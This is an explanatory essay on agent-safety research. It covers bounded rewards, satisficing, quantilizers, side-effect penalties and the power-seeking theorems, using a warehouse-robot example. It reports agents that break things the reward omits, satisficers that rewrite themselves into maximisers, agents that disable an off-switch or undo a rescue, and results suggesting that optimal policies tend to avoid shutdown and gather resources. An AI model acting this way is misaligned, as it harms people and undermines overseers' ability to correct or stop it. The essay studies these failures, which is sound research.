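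The same thing can happen with quantity. A score of $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ parcels stays below 1, but each additional parcel still raises it. A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) uses this formula, with paperclips, to distinguish a score that is only bounded from one with a cutoff. For the robot, a score with a cutoff might be $\min(n, 100)$, which gives no credit for the 101st parcel. This removes the incentive to go beyond 100 parcels, but the robot still has an incentive to make the first 100 more certain.

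Adding a bounded goal to an unbounded one leaves the total unbounded. If the robot gets its capped parcel reward plus 0.001 for every second that the dock stays clear, its total reward can grow without limit over time. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue that a superintelligence with many preferences would probably never be satisfied, because a single insatiable preference would give it a use for all remaining resources. That follows if taking the resources doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about more. A stronger preference for leaving other people's property alone could outweigh the gain, but the designers would have to build that preference in.

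Bounded preferences may still be useful in weaker systems. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying some unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources and the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously, because refusing would needlessly give the AI a reason to work against them. But it warns that this stops being a solution once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

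### Satisficing

*Satisficing* means accepting a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The 0-or-1 cauldron score is already satisficing in one sense, because an outcome is either satisfactory or not, and that did not restrain the broom. Arbital therefore puts the threshold on expected utility and accepts any plan $\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \ge 0.95$$

Simply filling the cauldron satisfies the rule, with a 0.99 probability of success. The broom has no reason to prefer the drastic plan, which would raise the probability to 0.9999, so it is no longer pushed towards certainty. According to Arbital, this rule seems to make filling the cauldron a bounded task.

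But the drastic plan also meets the threshold, as does flooding the workshop if that fills the cauldron. The threshold removes the incentive to take extreme measures but doesn't rule them out, so the outcome depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. A robot that tried familiar plans before strange ones might be harmless, while one that picked at random from every plan it could imagine might cause harm.

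Armstrong's objection concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. If $U$ is the utility, then in general

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer for } U \text{ exists}]$$

The easiest acceptable plan for a satisficer facing a complicated problem may be to turn itself into a maximiser, which then solves the problem. Armstrong allows for exceptions to the inequality, such as when other agents punish maximisers.

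Several commenters were unconvinced. One asked why an agent already above its threshold would bother to change. Armstrong replied that remaining a satisficer might not be enough to meet the target, and another commenter, BruceyB, supplied a case. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse in order to get 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is

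$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 9 = 8.5$$

As a maximiser, Sally would wait for the 10, and her expectation would be exactly 9. She can meet her target only by rewriting herself. This is true only because she chooses one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the 9 and remain a satisficer, though she would play this game exactly as a maximiser would.

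Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous, unless their programming rules out tricks such as becoming maximisers. His argument supports only the weaker claim that becoming a maximiser can be an acceptable plan for a satisficer, and occasionally the only one. The satisficing rule does not generally favour that plan, and a robot that can only roll, turn and lift cannot carry it out.

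Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about laziness. A person who hates work might still build a tireless servant if that were easy, so *Can we just make it lazy?*, another supplement to their book, states that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium". Developers could penalise an AI for trying too hard on practice problems, but *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that this would be only a superficial fix, and would fail as the system became able to cure cancer or modify itself. Their main reason is that a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes only a little and avoids building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a lesson from research so far, not as a theorem or an experimental result.

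Others look for different designs because of the problems with maximising. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* questions whether there is any objective function that a powerful AI could maximise and still behave morally, and calls for much more work on agents that do not maximise one.

### Quantilizing

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to choose among good-enough plans. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution $D$, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks from that at random. Leaving aside ties at the cutoff, it chooses action $a$ with probability

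$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $q = 1$ this is imitation, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches maximising over the actions that $D$ allows. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Multiplying by any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, and adding up over all actions, gives Taylor's bound:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

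MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

Suppose the fastest route goes through the glassware and does £2,000 of damage, and one in a thousand human drivers takes it. The drivers' expected damage is £2 per trip. A maximiser always takes this route. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the fastest tenth of the drivers' trips, so it takes the route once in a hundred trips and its expected damage is £20 per trip. With $q = 0.001$, only the destructive route would be left, and the quantilizer would do as much damage as the maximiser.

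Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. Quantilizing gets the highest expected utility of any strategy that makes no action more than a given number of times as likely as it is in the base distribution (Carey, 2019, *When to use quantilization*).

Quantilizing also addresses Armstrong's objection that a satisficer may accept a plan to build a maximiser just because the plan works. If that plan has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution $D$, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it with probability at most one in 100,000, however well it scores. The quantilizer could still choose such a plan, and the limit is only useful if $D$ makes such plans rare.

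MIRI lists that dependence on the base distribution as a limitation, along with poor behaviour in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Repetition is a serious problem for a robot that acts every second. If it quantilizes each action separately with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of two actions can become 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a sequence of three 1,000 times. Over a shift of 28,800 seconds, the bound on harm from a particular sequence becomes meaningless. Quantilizing once over plans for the whole shift restores the factor of 10, but the robot then does only about as well as a driver on the best day in ten. Arbital adds that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable to begin with.

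Some methods in current use resemble quantilizing. *Explained Simply*, a discussion of Taylor's idea, suggests drawing $N$ actions from the base distribution and taking the best. An action must be drawn to be chosen, so its probability rises by at most a factor of $N$, and the cost bound holds with $N$ in place of $1/q$. The discussion also compares quantilizing with the KL penalty that developers use when training language models from human feedback. Dreamer 4's penalty for leaving its cloned policy is of the same kind. A KL penalty protects much less against rare disasters than quantilizing does, because KL divergence averages over actions and does not cap the increase in each action's probability. A policy could raise an action's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a ten-million-fold increase, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A 0.1-quantilizer can have a divergence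 as high as about 2.3, yet it can never raise any action's probability more than tenfold.

### Task-directed AI

Yudkowsky's proposal concerns the whole system, not just its rule for choosing plans. *Task AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "Genie" and contrasts it with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes the aim as an AGI that can paint all cars pink without filling every place it could ever reach with pink cars.

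A task-directed AI could ask its users about an unclear order, and its developers could limit its abilities to what its tasks required. Telling it how to cure cancer without killing patients might also be easier than giving it a complete account of human values. According to *Task AGI*, this approach might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". But it also gives users ongoing control over the system, which they may be tempted to misuse.

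Giving a system a bounded task does not ensure that it will carry the task out moderately. A process inside the system that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, for example, could be unbounded even if the task is not. Arbital therefore also requires the system to have little impact on everything else, and to accept a good-enough result for both the task and the impact. The three requirements are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, an AI that tried to reduce its impact to exactly zero could go to extremes, which accepting a good-enough result is supposed to prevent.

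None of this explains how to build such a system. One variety in *Task AGI*, the "known-algorithm" AI, modifies itself little or not at all and would have less opportunity to become a maximiser. But even a bounded task leaves the way the AI should carry it out mostly unspecified. For example, a robot that stops after delivering 100 parcels might push through the glassware while delivering the first.

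## Why a planner damages what its reward leaves out

The robot that pushes through the glassware on its way to the dock is one case of a general argument about whatever a reward omits. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, quote a short version from 2016, in which Dario Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with a narrow objective might cause major disruptions for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. Step by step, the argument runs:

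1. The reward scores only a few features of the world.
2. The world links those features to others, so giving up some of an unscored feature can buy more of a scored one.
3. The planner can find plans that make this trade.
4. The planner carries out the plan with the highest return.
5. The planner therefore gives up unscored features whenever doing so raises the return at all.

The words "at all" matter. An agent that gave a vase some weight $w$ would break it only if

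$$\text{gain in return} > w \times \text{damage}$$

A task reward sets $w = 0$, so any gain is enough for the planner to cause damage, however great. Premise 1 is true of every task reward by definition. The other premises depend on the environment and the planner.

### A vase and four steps

Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the dock in 10 steps by a careful route, or in 6 by a route that breaks a vase. The delivery earns 1 either way. At $\gamma = 0.997$ the two plans are worth

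$$0.997^{10} \approx 0.970 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.997^{6} \approx 0.982$$

and the vase breaks for a gain of about 0.012.

The designer could reverse the choice by charging the robot an amount $c$ for the vase. If it would break on the third step, the careful route wins when

$$0.982 - 0.997^3\,c < 0.970$$

which means a charge above about 0.012. A charge this small protects the vase only while the careful route stays short. With $c = 0.02$, the robot will take up to 12 steps to spare the vase. If the staff block an aisle and the careful route grows to 13 steps, the robot breaks it.

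Calculating from a single delivery can also understate the gain from breaking the vase. Suppose the vase is all that blocks the short route, and the robot makes one delivery every 10 steps while the vase stands and one every 6 steps once it is gone. Over an endless run of deliveries, the discounted total is about 32.8 with the vase standing and 55.0 with it gone. Breaking the vase is then worth about 22, so a charge of 0.02 based on one delivery is roughly a thousand times too small.

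### When the task and its surroundings do not compete

Breaking things doesn't always earn the robot more reward. If shards under the wheels added five steps to the short route, it would take 11 steps and the robot would go round the vase. If somebody then fitted tyres that shards didn't slow, the robot would take the short route and break the vase. With a single delivery and $\gamma = 1$, both routes would score 1, and the reward would give the robot no reason to break the vase or to spare it.

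*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested a baseline agent with no protection against side effects in small grid worlds. The agent reliably did damage only where damage saved steps. Its performance was scaled from 0 for the harmful behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour. In the Box world, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good, and the agent scored 0. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off. It usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8. In the Vase world, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, so doing the task also protects the vase. There it scored 0.98.

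The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the omitted-variable argument in mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but the objective depends on only $k$ of them, he writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". For example, suppose the robot chooses its speed $v$ and its distance $d$ from people, and the layout of the floor requires $v + d \le 10$. If only speed counts, the best choice is $v = 10$ and $d = 0$. If the floor were wide enough that speed and distance did not compete, maximising $v$ would not push $d$ towards any particular value.

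*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that Russell's claim is not obviously true. According to the post, the claim probably holds when maximising the scored variables takes them to values that would not occur naturally, but it may not hold when they only need to reach ordinary values. A robot that needs a speed of only 4 can still keep a distance of 6, although nothing in its reward makes it do so.

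### Weak planners and clumsy ones

A planner that never finds the 6-step route through the vase takes the 10-step route and does no harm. If a crude planner draws plans at random and carries out the best one, and one plan in a thousand goes through the vase, it has about a 5% chance of finding such a plan in 50 draws. The chance rises to 55% with 800 draws and 99% with 5,000. The reward is the same in each case, so a reward that looked harmless in tests of a weak planner may cause harm once the planner is upgraded.

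Lack of skill can also cause damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests this in a game built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal square and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn nothing, but they are fragile and often lie in the way. To measure side effects, the researchers run the board for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes, do the same with a board the agent never touched, and compare where the cells of each type lie. This measure can catch damage that develops after rewards have stopped counting.

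The agents learned from reward alone, without a world model. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents got better at the task but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the remaining damage partly to mistakes, but mostly to rewards that conflicted with safety. On one type of level, the agent only has to reach an exit and can walk through either a fragile green pattern or a yellow one that would soon grow back. The green pattern is much easier to cross, so an agent that maximises reward destroys it. On some easier levels, many agents left the green cells intact even though they had no incentive to.

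Premise 4 can also fail. Quantilizers do not simply choose the plan with the highest return, and neither do agents kept close to human behavior, such as Dreamer 4.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of the argument. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that a human cares about. For the warehouse, these might include deliveries, intact glassware and the safety of the staff. The human's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. So does a function $C(s)$, and only states with

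$$C(s) \le 0$$

are feasible. Once the world reaches this limit, more of one attribute means less of another. The human gives the robot a *proxy* utility function that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. If some glassware were still intact at the end, the robot could break a little more of it, use the freed resources to make more deliveries, and get a higher proxy score, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

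Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The human cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, because attention and screen space are limited. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with each proxy attribute at 1 and each of the others at 7.

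| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first, because the attributes the proxy measures start out neglected, but it later falls below its starting value. If the system were stopped halfway, true utility would still be higher than at the start.

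The loss in this table is small because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Take any level of utility $u$, however low, and consider the states that are both feasible and at least that good:

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If compactness fails, this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

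The condition fails, for example, when there are two attributes, with $U = s_1 + s_2$ and the limit $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$. The robot can trade $s_2$ for $s_1$ along the limit forever, but this does no harm. Each unit gained is worth exactly as much as the unit lost, so utility stays at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if utility and the constraint are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and two further conditions hold. The first is that an extra unit of an attribute adds less utility, relative to the resources it takes up, as the attribute increases, and that this ratio tends to zero. The second is that an extra unit always takes up at least some fixed amount of resources. The first condition seems to fit parcels, since the five-hundredth parcel of the day probably matters less than the safety of a person standing in front of the robot.

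The theorem assumes premises 2 to 4. In the theorem, $C$ rises with every attribute, so sacrificing any attribute frees resources for any other, but a real vase in a far corner of the warehouse may have no bearing on deliveries. The theorem also requires the robot to push the proxy to its limit, which no existing agent does in an open environment. It doesn't give the time at which utility starts to fall, which could be long after the shift ends. The harm is unlimited only if some omitted attribute can get very bad, as human safety can when a robot injures people, whereas the damage from broken vases is limited by the number of vases.

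Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its present level, so a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes. In the second, the human keeps replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. This improves the outcome for a while if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. If the robot might waste resources, the human can't guarantee a better outcome than switching it off immediately.

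### Penalising side effects by reachability

Keeping omitted attributes constant requires some measure of change that does not depend on a list. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out some tasks, such as making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The penalty strength $\beta$ should be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the small gain from breaking a vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

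The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing to the penalty. This *unreachability* measure failed in the Box world, scoring 0 with every baseline. After pushing the box sideways, the agent can move it back but ends up on the other side of it, so it cannot restore the exact starting state. The penalty was therefore as large as for pushing the box into the corner.

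*Relative reachability* counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the agent can never reach $y$, and with discounting it falls as the number of steps increases. In the warehouse, without discounting, if the vase is intact in half of all possible states, breaking it makes that half unreachable, so $d_{RR} = 0.5$. The penalty $\beta d_{RR}$ then outweighs the gain of 0.012 for any $\beta$ above about 0.024.

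The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. With two vases, breaking one leaves half the combinations reachable and breaking both leaves a quarter, so the penalty goes from 0.5 to 0.75. With a hundred vases, breaking the first still gives a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all of them gives just under 1. Once an agent has broken several, breaking another would therefore add very little to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This could help, but it would bring back part of the work of specifying what matters.

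### The choice of baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. In the Sushi world, the customer eating the dish counts as an irreversible change, so the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

Another candidate is the *inaction* baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This baseline led to *offsetting* in the Vase world, where the vase breaks if nobody acts. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back so that it would break, because an intact vase was a deviation from the baseline.

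The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It charges the agent once for rescuing the vase, when the reward arrives, and leaves nothing to offset. In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines. With discounted relative reachability, the results were:

| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
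|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | high | high | high |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
| Vase | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |

In the Sushi and Vase worlds, a badly chosen penalty turned an agent that usually behaved well into one that reliably did harm.

Comparing one step at a time misses delayed effects. If a robot sets a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues handle this by simulating both branches forward with no further action, which requires a model of the environment. In their experiments, the agent had a perfect model.

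Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of comparison. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on such a road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilt it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley add that the agent might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

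### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure something other than reachable states. They give the agent a set of *auxiliary* reward functions $R_i$, which it does not pursue, and have it learn how well it could do at each of them. The penalty for action $a$ is the total change in these prospects, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

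$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the best return on auxiliary reward $i$ that the agent could get after taking action $a$. Suppose the robot has three auxiliary rewards and could still earn 10 on each after doing nothing. If breaking the vase changes these to 10, 4 and 9, the penalty is 7 out of 30. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the value Turner and colleagues used, the robot loses about 0.16, far more than the 0.012 it stood to gain.

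The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 functions that gave each state a random value between 0 and 1, and found that five were enough. Their explanation is that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, including the correct goal that nobody wrote down. Broken equipment, for example, is useless for making any kind of widget.

They tested the method in five grid worlds to see whether the agent wedges a crate in a corner, bumps into a person, disables an off-switch, rescues a vase and then undoes the rescue, or stops a pallet on its way to someone. The full version plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model. Each of the other versions changes one design choice.

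| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline) | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, full version | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Without a model | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
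| Inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Penalty for decreases only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The version without a model failed the off-switch test because of a delayed effect. Disabling the switch one step earlier rather than one step later changes the relevant auxiliary value by only 1, while disabling it rather than being shut down changes that value by $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the $\gamma$ of 0.996 used. The full version passed by simulating far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

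The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so that the agent has no incentive to escape correction by increasing its options. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can also discourage desirable changes. Even finishing the task incurs a penalty, because in these worlds reaching the goal ends the episode and leaves nothing more to earn on any auxiliary reward. The agent therefore receives $1 - \lambda$ for success, and it never finishes if $\lambda$ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large $\lambda$ and reducing it until the agent does something useful.

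### From grid worlds to SafeLife

Relative reachability in its exact form compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world. SafeLife has far too many states for it, and its boards can be chaotic, so Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simpler penalty for each cell that differed from the starting board. A penalty of 1 per cell gave the best compromise, but the agents still caused a lot of damage. Stronger penalties made them do nothing. On boards with *spawners*, which create new cells at random, the penalized agents tended to destroy the spawners to stop the board from changing, much as the agent in the Sushi world removed the dish.

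*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. Learning values for many random rewards over whole boards would have taken far too much experience, so the agent preserves its ability to earn just one auxiliary reward. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner counts this as a demonstration that the method scales to complex environments. SafeLife is much more varied than the five grid worlds, with randomly generated levels and damage that spreads over time, but it is still a game on a finite grid. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate "virtual safety agent", intended for reuse across tasks.

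### Cost limits inside a world model

If designers know which events they want to prevent, they can count them separately from the reward and set a limit. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added this to DreamerV3. Their agent's world model predicts a cost at each step as well as a reward, and a second critic estimates the costs beyond the imagined rollout. The agent looks for the policy with

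$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b$$

where $J^R$ is the expected return, $J^C$ the expected total cost and $b$ the limit. One way to solve this uses a multiplier $\lambda_p$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda_p \ge 0}\; J^R(\pi) - \lambda_p\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big)$$

The multiplier acts as a penalty weight that automatically rises while costs exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. For the warehouse vase, the designer would not have to know whether the right penalty was 0.012 or 22.

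Some versions of SafeDreamer plan in the background, like DreamerV3, and others search before each action. The search draws 500 action sequences of 15 steps each and repeats this six times, concentrating on the better ones. It keeps the sequences whose projected cost is under the limit and picks those with the highest return. If too few are under the limit, it picks the ones with the lowest cost.

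In simulated robot tasks that involve reaching goals, pushing boxes and pressing buttons among obstacles, the background version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent built on the first Dreamer, with 94.3% lower costs. Huang and colleagues also compared it with ordinary DreamerV3, which optimises the reward alone, on two driving tasks:

| Task | Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
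| Car-Racing (cost: wheel skids) | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (cost: hitting barriers and fences) | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

In Car-Racing, DreamerV3 skidded on about 580 steps per episode and earned less than 2% more reward than an agent that hardly skidded. This is the vase calculation in a trained agent with a learned world model, although the only harm was skidding in a simulator. In FormulaOne, avoiding the barriers reduced the reward by about a fifth, so the conflict between task and surroundings was larger. In some of the robot tasks there was hardly any conflict, and SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward with almost no safety violations.

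Huang and colleagues warn that SafeDreamer's search may miss a hazard more than 15 steps ahead, which is partly why they added the multiplier and the cost critic to it. The searching versions also had difficulty finding the best method in the box-pushing task, which is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The background version discovered it. The searching versions presumably sampled too few sequences, and ones that were too short. A stronger search would find more strategies that serve the task, including any that do damage nobody has penalized.

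For most tasks that use camera images, Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2.0 instead of 0, because small errors in the predicted costs would otherwise have made every plan look unsafe. The agent's ability to reduce costs also depended heavily on how well its world model reconstructed what the robot saw. A model that left out the glass, as value equivalence permits, could not predict the cost of breaking it.

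But the greatest weakness is that people have to write the costs. In Car-Racing the cost is 1 if any wheel skids and 0 otherwise. In MetaDrive, another driving simulator, it is 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A warehouse robot whose only cost is for broken vases would still block a fire door to save a second. Turner and colleagues make the same objection to constraints in general, because designers cannot be assumed to know all the relevant ones.

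### Work since 2025

Recent work builds on both approaches. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a DreamerV3 world model on recorded driving data and includes safety estimates in the imagined rollouts, with guidance from a vision-language model. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines how an action would change several value functions relative to the stepwise inaction baseline, and penalises only decreases. The same design choice made Turner and colleagues' agent fail the off-switch test.

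*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by allowing any scoring function in place of the auxiliary values and by adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This removes some of the guesswork in choosing $\lambda$, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

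Adding the missing features to the reward by hand can also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives a little credit for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward $M$ but requires the agent to spend many steps in an ordinary state, so the average reward per step is low. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal can average $M/20$ per step indefinitely, so a policy that maximises average reward stays there. If the warehouse robot earned a small reward for every second it spent fully charged, it might never leave the charger.

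Side effects are also a concern for language-model agents that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites as background relative reachability and a method that uses the order of observations to learn which actions are reversible. The paper trains agents on both correct examples and examples of what not to do, but adding the negative examples brought no improvement over fine-tuning on the correct ones alone. In test tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask.

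## Whether longer horizons favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown

A robot that earns reward only for delivering parcels still has a reason to charge its battery. Charging is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent seeks because it helps achieve another goal. Some instrumental goals would help with almost any task. A switched-off robot can't deliver parcels, sweep the floor or guard the glassware, so each of these tasks would give it a reason to stay on.

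*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, including survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping their own goals unchanged. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom are its best-known advocates. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many if not all of these means can count as ways of seeking power.

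Resources usually cost something before they pay off, and this is where the horizon comes in. Suppose the warehouse robot earns reward at a steady rate and could stop work for $k$ steps to fit a second arm, after which it would earn twice as much. Stopping raises the return if

$$2\gamma^k > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } k < \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln\gamma} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-\gamma}$$

The robot would stop for at most 6 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, 230 steps with $\gamma = 0.997$, and 6,931 steps with $\gamma = 0.9999$. The longest worthwhile investment grows in proportion to the effective horizon.

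That calculation covers one reward and one investment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines what holds for most reward functions.

### A dead end and a hub

In one example, a robot moves around a map with five places. From Start, it can go to Hub or to Off, where it remains whatever it does. At Hub, it can stay, or move to bay A or bay B and stay there.

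$$\text{Off} \;\leftarrow\; \text{Start} \;\rightarrow\; \text{Hub} \;\leftrightarrow\; \{A, B\}$$

Suppose an observer knows the map but not the reward, and treats the reward for each place as an independent random number between 0 and 1. Multiplying every return by $1-\gamma$ puts it on the same scale of 0 to 1. Going to Off is then worth $r_{\text{Off}}$, and going to Hub is worth

$$(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{Hub}} + \gamma \max(r_{\text{Hub}}, r_A, r_B)$$

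because the robot collects the reward at Hub once and then settles in the best of three places. One random number averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4. The chance that $r_{\text{Off}}$ falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number, so the chance that Hub is the better choice is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{3\gamma}{4} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{4}$$

This is 50% at $\gamma = 0$, 62.5% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and nearly 75% at $\gamma = 0.997$. With 98 bays instead of two, it would rise to 99% as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Off is usually the worse choice because it is only one place, whereas Hub gives access to several, not because anything here rewards survival itself.

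### What "power" and "tend" mean

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average return that an agent could obtain from it, taken over a range of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the value of the state under the best policy for reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot change that reward, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With random rewards, Off has a POWER of 1/2 and Hub has 3/4 for any discount factor $\gamma$.

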